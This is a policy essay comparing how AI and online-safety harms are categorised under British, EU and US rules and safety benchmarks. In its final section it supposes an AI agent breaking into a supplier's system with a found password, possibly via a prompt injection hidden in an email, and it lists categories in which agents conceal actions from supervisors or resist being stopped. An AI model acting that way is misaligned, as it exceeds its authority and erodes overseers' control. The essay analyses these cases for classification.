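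The change of subject was partly a move toward trust and safety, although the new name suggests the opposite. Fraud and child sexual abuse, which are among moderators' oldest concerns, both gained a dedicated team. Responsible AI, the field that studies unfair systems, lost out. The word "security" fits engineers' distinction between deliberate attack and accident only loosely, since a model can escape its developers' control without an attacker.

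In the United States, the dispute was over the wording of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Companies and auditors use the framework widely. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The same day, the president signed an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance in December on how to apply the order.

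The administration cited free speech as its reason. It argued that AI systems should pursue objective truth rather than what it called social engineering agendas, and it saw terms such as "misinformation" as a way for officials to press their views on developers. The worry extends beyond one party or country. CELE in Argentina and the British critics of "legal but harmful" had raised similar concerns about who defines harmful speech.

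The argument is weaker for discrimination, because many of the faults have nothing to do with opinions. Koenecke and colleagues found in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) that speech recognition got nearly twice as many words wrong for Black speakers as for white speakers. An engineer can measure and reduce that gap without taking a political position, and removing the term "discrimination" from a framework does not change the error rate. Misinformation is harder, because somebody has to decide what is false. But a wrong polling date is easier to settle than a disputed claim about a candidate, and listing the two separately would give the critics less to object to.

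All three subjects come up often in the literature. In the MIT repository, 63% of documents mention unfair discrimination, 46% mention misinformation and 38% mention environmental harm. These figures measure how often documents raise a subject, not how many people it hurts, so they can't settle what a government should work on. But an auditor who follows a federal framework edited to remove these subjects will have to look elsewhere for risks that many other lists include. A company with customers in several countries may still need to keep the deleted categories, under the names each local regulator uses.

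## Harm categories in law, from social media to chatbots, 2024 to 2026

A regulator can fine a company for ignoring the harm categories in a law, but not for ignoring a voluntary typology. In Britain and the European Union, a harm's legal category determines whether a company has to assess the risk, search for the material or explain why it removed a post. Lawmakers wrote most of these categories with social media and search engines in mind, and by 2026 regulators were trying to apply them to chatbots.

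### Britain's 18 kinds of illegal harm

The Online Safety Act 2023 lists more than 130 "priority offences", the crimes that online services must take particular care to guard against. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) groups them into 18 kinds.

| Kind | An offence it includes |
|---|---|
| Terrorism | Inviting support for a banned organisation |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Grooming a child |
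| Hate | Stirring up racial hatred |
| Harassment, stalking, threats and abuse | Threatening to kill someone |
| Controlling or coercive behaviour | Controlling a partner or relative |
| Intimate image abuse | Threatening to share an intimate photograph |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing extreme pornographic images |
| Sexual exploitation of adults | Controlling prostitution for gain |
| Human trafficking | Arranging someone's travel in order to exploit them |
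| Unlawful immigration | Helping someone enter the country illegally |
| Fraud and financial offences | Fraud by false representation |
| Proceeds of crime | Concealing criminal property |
| Drugs and psychoactive substances | Offering to supply a controlled drug |
| Firearms, knives and other weapons | Selling a knife to a child |
| Suicide and serious self-harm | Encouraging someone to harm themselves seriously |
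| Foreign interference | Interfering in British affairs for a foreign power |
| Animal cruelty | Causing an animal unnecessary suffering |
| Cyberflashing | Sending a picture of genitals to distress someone |

Services must assess each kind separately, and Ofcom expects them to rate each risk as negligible, low, medium or high. They must also consider any other crime that is likely on their service. The World Economic Forum's typology has no similar provision for unlisted harms. A company that fails to make a proper assessment can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

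The kinds vary greatly in breadth. The weapons kind draws on nine pieces of legislation, while cyberflashing is a single offence. Ofcom also uses two names for some kinds in the same document, such as "animal cruelty" and "animal welfare offence". Each name refers to a section of a statute, which settles what it covers, but in a voluntary typology two names might lead readers to apply two tests.

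Ofcom listed 17 kinds of priority illegal content until June 2026. The government had made cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm priority offences in December 2025, and Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) announced that self-harm would join suicide in a single kind and cyberflashing would become a separate one. A company must consider both suicide and self-harm but gives them one overall rating, so a forum where teenagers swap tips on cutting themselves could get the same rating as one that hosts suicide methods.

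Ofcom further divides child sexual exploitation and abuse into grooming, abuse images and web addresses that lead to abuse material. These need different safeguards, since hash matching cannot detect grooming. British law also uses "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) broadly, and Ofcom's glossary includes drawings, advice on how to abuse a child, and links to abuse images. INTERPOL's Baseline excludes drawn or rendered children, so a British CSAM total and a count of Baseline files cover different material.

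### How a service rates its risk

For each kind of illegal harm, a social network has to consider whether users might encounter illegal content and whether someone might use the service to commit or assist the crime. A man who tracks his former partner through her tagged photos may never post anything illegal, but he could be using the service for stalking or coercive control.

Ofcom illustrates the ratings with invented services. A video platform with 10 million British users has reduced hateful videos to 0.01% of views, but it still rates its risk as high. If each user watched 1,000 videos a month, that rate would mean a million views of hateful videos a month. A file-sharing service with only 60,000 users rates its risk of abuse images as high after a few known cases, because each case is so serious and the service cannot see what people share in closed groups. A gaming service with 15,000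 users and no complaints of fraud rates its fraud risk as low.

These examples combine likelihood with severity, as safety engineers do, but Ofcom defines harm more narrowly than an engineer would, covering only physical and psychological harm. Read strictly, the definition counts a pensioner's distress at losing her savings to a fake investment site, but not the loss itself. Ofcom doesn't apply it that strictly. In one example, a ticketing site rates its fraud risk as medium partly because the tickets are cheap.

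The label has practical consequences once a company applies it. From 30 September 2026, Ofcom expected certain higher-risk services to use hash matching, or something equally effective, against known intimate images shared without consent. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's record of the Act's progress, Ofcom contacted 25 services it considered high risk. Several began adopting a shared hash-matching system, and several others blocked British users. In October, Ofcom opened investigations into two adult services.

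A wrong risk rating can matter just as much. In April 2026 Ofcom questioned how the file-sharing service Transfer.it had assessed its risk of abuse images. Its owner, Mega, reassessed the risk and introduced perceptual hash matching, and Ofcom took no further action. In an Ofcom survey of 125 services, which Reed Smith summarises, only 67% had completed a risk assessment for illegal content. The sample was not representative, and nobody checked the quality of the assessments.

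### Content that is legal but harmful to children

Parliament dropped the "legal but harmful" duties for adults but kept duties to protect children from some lawful content. The Act sorts this content into three tiers.

| Tier | What it contains | Duty of a social network |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography; content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Prevent children of any age from encountering it |
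| Priority content | Abuse and hatred based on characteristics such as race or disability; bullying; serious violence; dangerous stunts; harmful substances | Protect children in the age groups at risk |
| Non-designated content | Anything else that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of British children | Protect children in the age groups at risk, if the company's assessment identifies such content |

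The last tier, non-designated content, covers any other content that meets a set test. In 2025, Ofcom's *The causes and impacts of online harms to children* identified two kinds. "Body stigma content" discriminates against or stigmatises people's bodies, and "depression content" promotes depression, hopelessness and despair. Ofcom concluded that both met the test, particularly because of the effects on children who encounter a lot of either.

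That reasoning is unusual for a list of content. Watching 200 gloomy videos in a week may considerably harm a fourteen-year-old, even if any one of them would not. Ofcom's glossary calls this cumulative harm, which can come from repeated exposure to one kind of content or from harmful combinations of content. A moderator who reviews videos one at a time could approve all 200, so to detect the harm the company would have to look at what its recommendation system sends to an individual child.

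In October 2026, Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) recommended moving both kinds up to priority content. It was Ofcom's first statutory report on the subject, which the law requires at least every three years. If ministers agree, companies will no longer have to decide whether such content meets the test.

James Baker (2026) called the depression category "itself depressing" in a post on the social media server of Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. He quoted a definition that includes content which "glamourises", "glorifies" or "romanticises" despair. He illustrated the post with *The Death of Chatterton*, Henry Wallis's painting of the young poet's suicide, under a mock Ofcom notice. Baker wrongly described the category as a "priority offence". Posting the painting would not be a crime, but a service might hide it from teenagers.

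His example exposes a weakness, since the painting romanticizes despair and hangs in a public gallery. Ofcom's argument about volume suggests a narrower remedy than hiding individual pictures. A service could leave the painting up but stop its algorithm from showing a child one such image after another. The detailed measures will determine whether companies do that or block whatever a classifier flags.

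The tiers cover only the content column of the four Cs. An adult asking a girl for a nude picture falls under grooming, which is one of the illegal harms. Endless scrolling is in neither the tiers nor the illegal harms. Ofcom treats such design features as risk factors, not harms.

It is too early to say that the tiers protect children. Most children told Ofcom they had seen harmful content within a four-week period, and Ofcom found no significant change in the nine months after the duties began. According to Reed Smith, Ofcom called this concerning.

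### The EU's systemic risks and its database of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess "systemic risks" from the design, operation and use of their services every year. The DSA doesn't define the term, but it lists four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
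- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Only the first item depends on illegality, and the others name what is harmed. This makes the DSA broader than Britain's list of offences. Under the DSA, a false rumour that keeps voters at home counts as a risk to elections whoever starts it, whereas Britain's priority offences would cover it mainly if a foreign power were behind it. The DSA's breadth also gives companies more freedom to decide what to examine. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group (2025), a coalition of digital rights organisations, complained in its *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports*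 that the companies concentrated on what users post and gave too little attention to the design of their own platforms.

The DSA also has a more detailed set of categories for individual decisions. When a platform removes or demotes a post or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons that specifies whether the content broke the law or the platform's own terms. All but the smaller platforms also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Companies originally had to choose one of 14 main categories:

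- animal welfare
- data protection and privacy violations
- illegal or harmful speech
- intellectual property infringements
- negative effects on civic discourse or elections
- non-consensual behaviour
- pornography or sexualised content
- protection of minors
- risk for public security
- scams and fraud
- self-harm
- scope of platform service
- unsafe and illegal products
- violence

"Scope of platform service" was the catch-all category for content that a service doesn't accept, whether or not it harms anyone, such as a post in the wrong language or an advertisement for goods that the site doesn't sell. One of its optional keywords was "nudity", so a company that removed a nude photograph could correctly file the decision either there or under pornography.

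*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) analysed 156 million statements, covering two months, from a database meant to explain moderation. The main reasons given were scope of service, which doesn't identify any harm, illegal or harmful speech, and pornography or sexualised content. Misinformation was relatively rare. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, a gap too large for differences in users' behaviour alone to explain.

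Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) studied all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. In *The Digital Services Act Transparency Database*, they compared the statements with the companies' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all for X. They concluded that the companies had followed the database's structure only in part, and that the structure was partly unsuitable for what the companies had to report.

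*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), a legal and statistical study of a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023, similarly concluded that the database left platforms a lot of discretion. Nearly all the statements cited the platform's own terms instead of a law. This is understandable, since a moderator can apply a company rule without working out whether a post is illegal in Germany, Ireland or Greece. But it means the legal-sounding categories mostly contain violations of private rules, which differ between companies.

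None of these studies can directly show whether two platforms give the same post the same label, because the database contains the reasons but not the posts. A researcher therefore can't find one video on two services and compare the entries. The Commission could find out by asking several companies to label the same thousand posts and measuring their agreement, as AIAAIC did with its volunteers.

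The elections category shows that a label may reveal little about how platforms moderate. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.58 billion moderation decisions by eight platforms over eight months around the European Parliament election of June 2024. It found no significant change in how the platforms moderated. The researchers could not tell whether the platforms did not adapt to the election or adapted in ways the database did not show.

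### The reporting templates of 2025

In November 2024, the Commission adopted standard templates for companies' transparency reports, which had previously used each company's own headings. Companies had to collect data in the new format from 1 July 2025. The Commission also changed the database's categories to match the templates.

The changes removed "scope of platform service", "pornography or sexualised content" and "non-consensual behaviour" as main categories. New categories included consumer information, cyber violence, and cyber violence against women. Image-based abuse now had a more obvious place, but a company has to know or guess the victim's sex to choose between the two cyber violence categories.

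The catch-all category remains, under the clearer name "other violation of the provider's terms and conditions". Its keywords include nudity and adult sexual material, so a company no longer has to choose between the old pornography and scope headings. This removes an overlap, but it also moves a very common reason for removal into the catch-all, which may well make that category larger. A chart that covers the periods before and after July 2025 will also show pornography disappearing as a main category, even if moderators removed as much of it as before.

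Platforms also don't have to give reasons for removing deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes much ordinary spam. The count for scams and fraud may therefore leave out many messages that a moderator would consider fraudulent. The templates made the names and reporting periods consistent, but reviewers at different companies may still interpret "cyber violence" differently.

### "Systemic risk" in the AI Act

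The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but for a different set of dangers. In the Act, it means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose AI models and can affect the whole EU market or cause widespread harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

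The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties behind it are not. It names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident, or makes one much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
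- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on a power grid.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Of the Code's four risks, only harmful manipulation closely resembles anything on the DSA's list, where it would come under public debate and elections. A weapons attack or cyberattack would threaten public security, but a platform assessing that risk would normally look at what people post, not at whether a model can design a pathogen. Loss of control has no counterpart on the DSA's list. The DSA also lists gender-based violence, risks to minors and the spread of illegal content, which are not among the Code's four risks.

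The lists differ so much because most of the DSA's entries are things that can be harmed, such as elections and health, while the Code's are ways a model can cause harm. A cyberattack on a hospital could appear in both, as "cyber offence" in the developer's assessment and as harm to public health in a list of effects. The two laws' definitions are more alike than their lists. The AI Act's definition also mentions health, security and rights, and the Code's signatories must look for risks beyond the four it names.

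The Code's first draft, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research. Neither was a separate item in the final version. Keeping discrimination as one might have brought the list closer to trust and safety, but, as with AILuminate's hazards, bias was hard to keep in a list built for testing models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, thinks the EU's rules are too weak. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), he objects that developers run their own evaluations and decide what counts as harmful behaviour. He contrasts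 this with European food law, which defines "safe" and has national authorities take samples.

The objection needs qualifying, because the Code fixes the names of four risks. But the developer still sets the level at which each risk becomes unacceptable, so two companies could both report on "harmful manipulation" and use thresholds that nobody can compare, as platforms do with "harmful speech".

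### ChatGPT as a search engine

Before a company categorizes a harm, it has to know whether the law covers its service. Each law defines its coverage differently.

| Law | What it covers | What can fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | Services where one user can encounter another's content; search services; services that publish pornography | A private conversation with a model that neither searches the web nor lets users share its answers |
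| DSA | Intermediaries, including platforms that spread users' content to the public and search engines | Text that a company's own model writes without searching |
| AI Act's rules on systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models, on any service | Harm from less capable models, or from people who use no model |

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU for the six months to September 2025, above the threshold of 45 million. The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it faces fines of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if it fails. The main duties start to apply four months after designation, around the end of 2026.

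Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, explains that the search engine label covers the parts of ChatGPT that retrieve information and largely leaves out its conversations. The DSA should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but it may not when the same user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. Yet a persuasive mistake could do more damage in that conversation, where the AI Act's category of harmful manipulation would be more relevant.

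The boundary will be difficult to apply. Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT about an extreme diet. It searches the web, summarises two articles and then offers, in its own words, to plan her meals at 600 calories a day. Only the summary resembles a search result, but she sees a single answer. An assessor who examined only the summary would miss the more dangerous offer, even though the DSA's list includes minors and physical well-being.

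The Commission's alternative was to classify ChatGPT as a very large online platform, the label for social networks and marketplaces, which would have brought moderation duties. But platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and Stan argues that applying that law to a chatbot would imply that a model's output is someone else's content.

This argument is persuasive about what the label "platform" would suggest, but the label would not have given OpenAI automatic immunity. The EU's hosting exemption covers information that users provide, and a court could have decided that OpenAI provides ChatGPT's answers itself. A company also loses the exemption if it knows about illegal content and does not act.

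The choice also affects what researchers can find out. Platforms have to send their reasons to the public database but search engines do not, so labelling ChatGPT a search engine creates no duty to record there when it refuses a request or suspends an account. Researchers have few other ways to see these decisions. Belli points out that outsiders can collect what a social network shows on public profiles, but only the user and the provider see a chatbot conversation. To audit a chatbot, researchers may have to ask users to donate their chats.

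With the designation, both of the EU's meanings of systemic risk apply to OpenAI. A recital of the AI Act, which is explanatory and not binding, covers models built into a very large platform or search engine. If a company manages the risks of such a model under the DSA, it is presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The DSA's list of risks has no equivalent of loss of control, so OpenAI can't rely on a search engine assessment for that risk.

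### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

Britain's gap has a similar cause. In November 2024, Ofcom told companies that existing duties applied to AI on social networks and search services, and listed measures such as making a named person accountable for compliance. But the Online Safety Act didn't mention chatbots as a type of service. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) lists three ways a chatbot can fall within the Act: by letting users share content with each other, by searching the internet, or by publishing pornographic content.

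Even the last route has a gap, because Ofcom's definition of pornography that is harmful to children excludes content that consists only of text. A sexually explicit story that a companion chatbot writes for a thirteen-year-old would fall under AILuminate's "sexual content" category but would not count as pornography under Ofcom's definition.

Ofcom's response to sexualised images that users made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, depended on the type of service, even though the same model could make the same picture of a woman on the social network X or in the separate Grok app. Early in 2026 Ofcom investigated X, where Grok is built in. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that AI-generated content counts as user-generated once someone shares it on such a network. But in February Ofcom decided against investigating xAI over the Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at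 the University of Glasgow.

Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a chatbot that the service itself controls is regulated content, even when the chatbot is built into a social network. Output that a user posts is clearly regulated, but if the company's own assistant sends it to one user, a lawyer could argue that no user generated it.

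The government promised on 16 February to bring chatbot providers under the duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). The law firm CMS explained that an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill gave ministers broad powers to change the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation. Secondary legislation is quicker than a new Act, but Parliament usually has less opportunity to examine or change it.

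On 8 December 2026 ministers opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives as the reason for the consultation that two chatbots with similar risks can have different protections. The minister for online safety, Ian Murray, said that families should have the same protection from illegal content wherever it appears. Providers would have to assess the risk that their service produces such content and take steps to reduce it. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament that year.

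Reuters's *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers asked how, rather than whether, to close the gap. They proposed a new category of AI services under Ofcom. The risks they named were child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, fraud, terrorist content, and encouragement of suicide or self-harm, all of which are already among the 18 kinds. The new category would therefore change who has duties without changing the list of harms.

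Besides chatbots, the services under discussion include image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds coding tools. An agent that opens 50 bank accounts for a fraudster may produce nothing that a victim reads. If ministers copied only the duty about encountering illegal content, the rules would not cover what that agent did. The duty to consider whether someone could use a service to commit a crime fits agents better, but it currently applies to services that connect users and not to search services.

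A list of crimes also works badly when nobody intends the harm. Encouraging suicide is an offence in Britain only if someone means to encourage or assist it. The Online Safety Act allows a bot's output to count as illegal content, and companies then have to consider the state of mind of whoever controls the bot. That works when a fraudster asks a chatbot for a fake bank message, because the fraudster is dishonest. But suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every night for a month, and its replies gradually begin to support his belief that his family would be better off without him. He is the victim and the developer did not intend the harm, so a company could argue that the conversation contains no illegal content. In June, Ofcom added research on chatbots to its evidence about suicide and self-harm.

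The tiers for children avoid this difficulty. Ofcom defines suicide content as content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, regardless of anyone's intention. If applied to chatbots, the tiers would cover the same conversation with a fifteen-year-old, as well as tips for an eating disorder, which are usually legal.

The December proposals, however, concern illegal content, so on their own they would not extend those tiers to standalone chatbots. In October, Ofcom had decided not to recommend a category for AI chatbot content because new legislation might cover it. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children were more likely to use chatbots than adults, about two thirds of whom did, and that both groups used them for companionship. The new rules would still have no category for a child's dependence on a companion chatbot that never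 produces illegal content.

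## The same cases under several schemes, and what a common typology must cover

Gaps in a list of harms are easiest to notice when classifying a specific case. Three cases test the main schemes well: a chatbot makes a sexual image of a real adult and someone posts it, a companion chatbot worsens a teenager's dependence and self-harm, and an AI agent breaks into a system nobody told it to enter.

The image case happened many times. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) explains that in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter a photograph of a real person by typing a few words. The chatbot case resembles one in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which a fourteen-year-old had a relationship with a Character.AI persona for several months before his death by suicide. In the agent case, which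 is invented, a company asks an agent to find out why a supplier's deliveries are late, and the agent logs in to the supplier's stock system with an old password it found in an email.

| Scheme | Sexual image of a real adult | Teenager's dependence and self-harm | Agent's break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum typology | Deceptive synthetic media; perhaps image-based abuse and gender-based violence | Promotion of self-harm, if the chatbot encouraged it; nothing for dependence | No clear entry |
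| Britain's Online Safety Act | Intimate image abuse, once someone shares it on a service the Act covers | Suicide and serious self-harm, if someone intended it; content that promotes self-harm to children, on a service the Act covers | None of the 18 kinds |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Cyber violence, or cyber violence against women, when a platform removes the post; illegal content and gender-based violence as systemic risks | Minors and mental well-being as systemic risks, on very large services only | No clear category |
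| AILuminate | Perhaps sexual content or sex-related crimes, but the main benchmark tests text | Suicide and self-harm, one answer at a time | Non-violent crimes, if an answer helps a person break in; nothing for the agent's own act |
| MIT domains | Malicious actors and misuse | Human-computer interaction | Depends on the cause |
| EU Code of Practice | None of the four named risks | None of the four, for a single teenager | Cyber offence or loss of control, but only on a larger scale |

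Another analyst could reasonably place some of these entries differently. But only the image case has a fairly clear place in most of the schemes, and even for that case the schemes classify different things.

### The image case

On 12 January 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced that Grok's images of undressed people might be intimate image abuse or pornography, and that its sexualised images of children might be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The user's request could be almost identical in each case. The label depends on the age of the person pictured, whether they consented and who can see the image, and a database that stores only the label loses this information.

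The label also determines X's duties. X must protect all its British users from encountering intimate image abuse and CSAM, which are priority illegal content, but it only has to keep pornography from children. Ofcom initially investigated both sets of duties. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that some age-restricted pornography was open to accounts whose users had not proved their age. X fixed this fault, which had little to do with Grok. As of 14 October, the investigation was still open, but Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content.

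British law distinguishes between several acts that the word "abuse" covers. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), it was already illegal to share an intimate image without consent, or to threaten to, even if the image was AI-generated. Creating or requesting such an image became illegal on 6 February 2026. A man who asked Grok for an intimate image of a colleague and kept it to himself would have committed the new offence on 7 February but not on 3 January. A database that recorded only "image-based abuse" would not distinguish between the two cases.

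On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including the spread of manipulated sexual images (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) traces the case to the DSA's articles on systemic risk. X replied that xAI had restricted image editing by 14 January, DW reported. Regulators in London and Brussels were therefore examining the decision to release the tool as well as the images, but the World Economic Forum's typology has entries only for the images.

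Since the first week of December 2026, the EU has also banned AI tools for "nudifying" people. The ban applies to a type of tool, while the DSA's categories are based on illegal content and the things that content may damage. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules of this sort or should enforce the ones it has.

The Code of Practice has the most awkward gap. xAI signed its safety and security chapter, and none of the four systemic risks named there covers sexual images of people who did not consent. Signatories must also look for other risks, but the list would not have led xAI to this one.

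Researchers who counted the images used different categories again. Vergnolle gives a figure of at least 23,000 CSAM images. The research group AI Forensics worked from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53%, and that 81% of those images showed people who presented as women. A lawful picture of someone in a bikini could count towards the 53%. Neither Vergnolle's figure nor those from AI Forensics show how many adults suffered intimate image abuse.

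### The companion chatbot case

A law can have the right category for a harm and still not apply to the service where the harm occurs. British law has categories for content that encourages self-harm, but a companion app that only talks with its user can fall outside the Online Safety Act. The government's December proposals would close that gap for illegal content, but not for user dependence.

The DSA has a similar limit, because a companion app that never shows one user's content to another may not count as a platform. The European Commission has used the DSA against designs that keep people watching. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a preliminary finding in February that the endless scroll on TikTok, a very large platform, could push users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The European Commission's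 *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* adds a second preliminary finding, about a "rabbit hole effect" in TikTok's recommendations. Both findings concern what a service does to people over time, which is also the worry about companion chatbots.

AILuminate would catch an answer that encouraged the teenager to hurt himself, but it would miss the months of conversation before that because it scores each answer separately. Jiao and colleagues point out that a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. The EU Code's "harmful manipulation" concerns large populations or important decision-makers. A product that made a million teenagers dependent might qualify, but nobody could establish that from one teenager's case.

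MIT's domain for human-computer interaction fits the dependence best. Its weakness is that a moderator looking for self-harm would not think to search there.

Jiao and colleagues classified the harm to the boy in the Character.AI death as "loss of life", under physical and health harms, and the harm to the public as "damage to public health". The emotional relationship appears only in the field for what went wrong, as "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". Their scheme allows only one harm to an individual per incident, so they had to choose between the death and what led to it. If the boy had survived, they would probably have classified the same conversations under psychological harm. A researcher studying dependence therefore has to search by cause as well as by harm to avoid missing the worst cases.

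### The agent case

An investigator who reads the supplier's log sees a login with a valid password. The log does not show why the agent used it, and most AI safety categories depend on the reason. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for agents and used ten risk categories, at least five of which could apply:

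- **Direct misuse:** an employee secretly told the agent to break in.
- **Indirect prompt injection:** somebody hid an instruction in an email that the agent read.
- **Tool misuse:** the agent meant to open the company's own stock system and used the wrong address.
- **Goal misalignment:** the agent ignored an obvious limit because the login was the quickest way to finish its task.
- **Autonomy and control:** the agent also concealed the login from its supervisors or resisted their attempts to stop it.

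When an agent misuses a tool, Li and colleagues classify the harm by its root cause instead of its surface behaviour. This is sensible for prevention, since a filter for hidden instructions won't help if the agent typed the wrong address. They also found that the categories measure different things. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks covering misuse, prompt injection and goal misalignment, and compared the rankings using Kendall's W. This statistic is 1 when all the rankings match and near 0 when they show no agreement. W was 0.10, so a company that reports a good score for "agent safety" has revealed little unless it names the risk.

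But the supplier has to report the break-in today, and the investigation may take weeks. The supplier therefore needs to describe the act (unauthorised access) without committing to a cause.

Trust and safety lists barely cover the act, because most of them concern harm to people and the victim here is a company. Britain left hacking out of its online harms plans in 2019 because other laws dealt with it. One of those laws, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, applies to a person who knows the access is unauthorised. It would cover the employee who gave a secret order, but not an employee who asked only about late deliveries and knew nothing of the login.

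The EU Code comes closest to covering this case, but it is meant for larger incidents. The break-in is too small to count as "cyber offence", and an agent that logs out when told to has not escaped control. Yet a hundred break-ins like this one might be the best early warning a regulator could get, so it would be a mistake to record only incidents that reach the Code's threshold.

### What published crosswalks lose

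If every organisation keeps its own scheme, a crosswalk could in principle translate between them. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) includes one from AILuminate to the EU Code. It splits AILuminate's specialised advice hazard into elections, finance, health and law, which turns the 12 hazards into 15 categories, and assigns each category to one of the Code's risks.

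| EU Code risk | AILuminate categories assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Cyber offence | Intellectual property; privacy |
| Harmful manipulation | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; defamation; hate; sexual content; advice on elections, finance, health and law |
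| Loss of control | None |

Twelve of the 15 categories end up under harmful manipulation, although few of them have much to do with distorting a population's beliefs, and an erotic story clearly does not. AILuminate's non-violent crimes category includes cybercrime, so a request for malware would count as manipulation, while a request to copy a film illegally would count as a cyber offence.

Galisai and colleagues describe their approach as inspired by the Code and do not claim that it is an official mapping. But they report test results under the Code's headings, which could mislead a regulator, because their failure rate for "harmful manipulation" mostly covers crime, sex and bad advice.

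*BELLS-O*, the evaluation of tools that supervise language models, interprets the same Code differently. It separates harmful manipulation from hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and illegal activities. In the same year, two teams took the term "harmful manipulation" from the same source and published figures that are hardly comparable.

A more accurate crosswalk would leave some cells empty and label the type of match in each of the others. "Indiscriminate weapons" is nearly equivalent to the Code's weapons risk, while "Privacy" overlaps with cyber offence only in some cases, such as when a model helps someone steal a database of home addresses. Readers could then see which totals they can convert between schemes.

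Merging categories also loses information. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reduced AILuminate's 12 hazards to seven classes for a small classifier that runs without specialised hardware.

| Class | What it combines |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
| Hate and defamation | Hate; defamation |
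| Sexual content | Sexual content; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Sensitive information | Privacy; intellectual property; leaks of confidential company information |
| Harmful advice | Specialised advice, and other harm that takes the form of advice |
| Illicit acts | Non-violent crimes |

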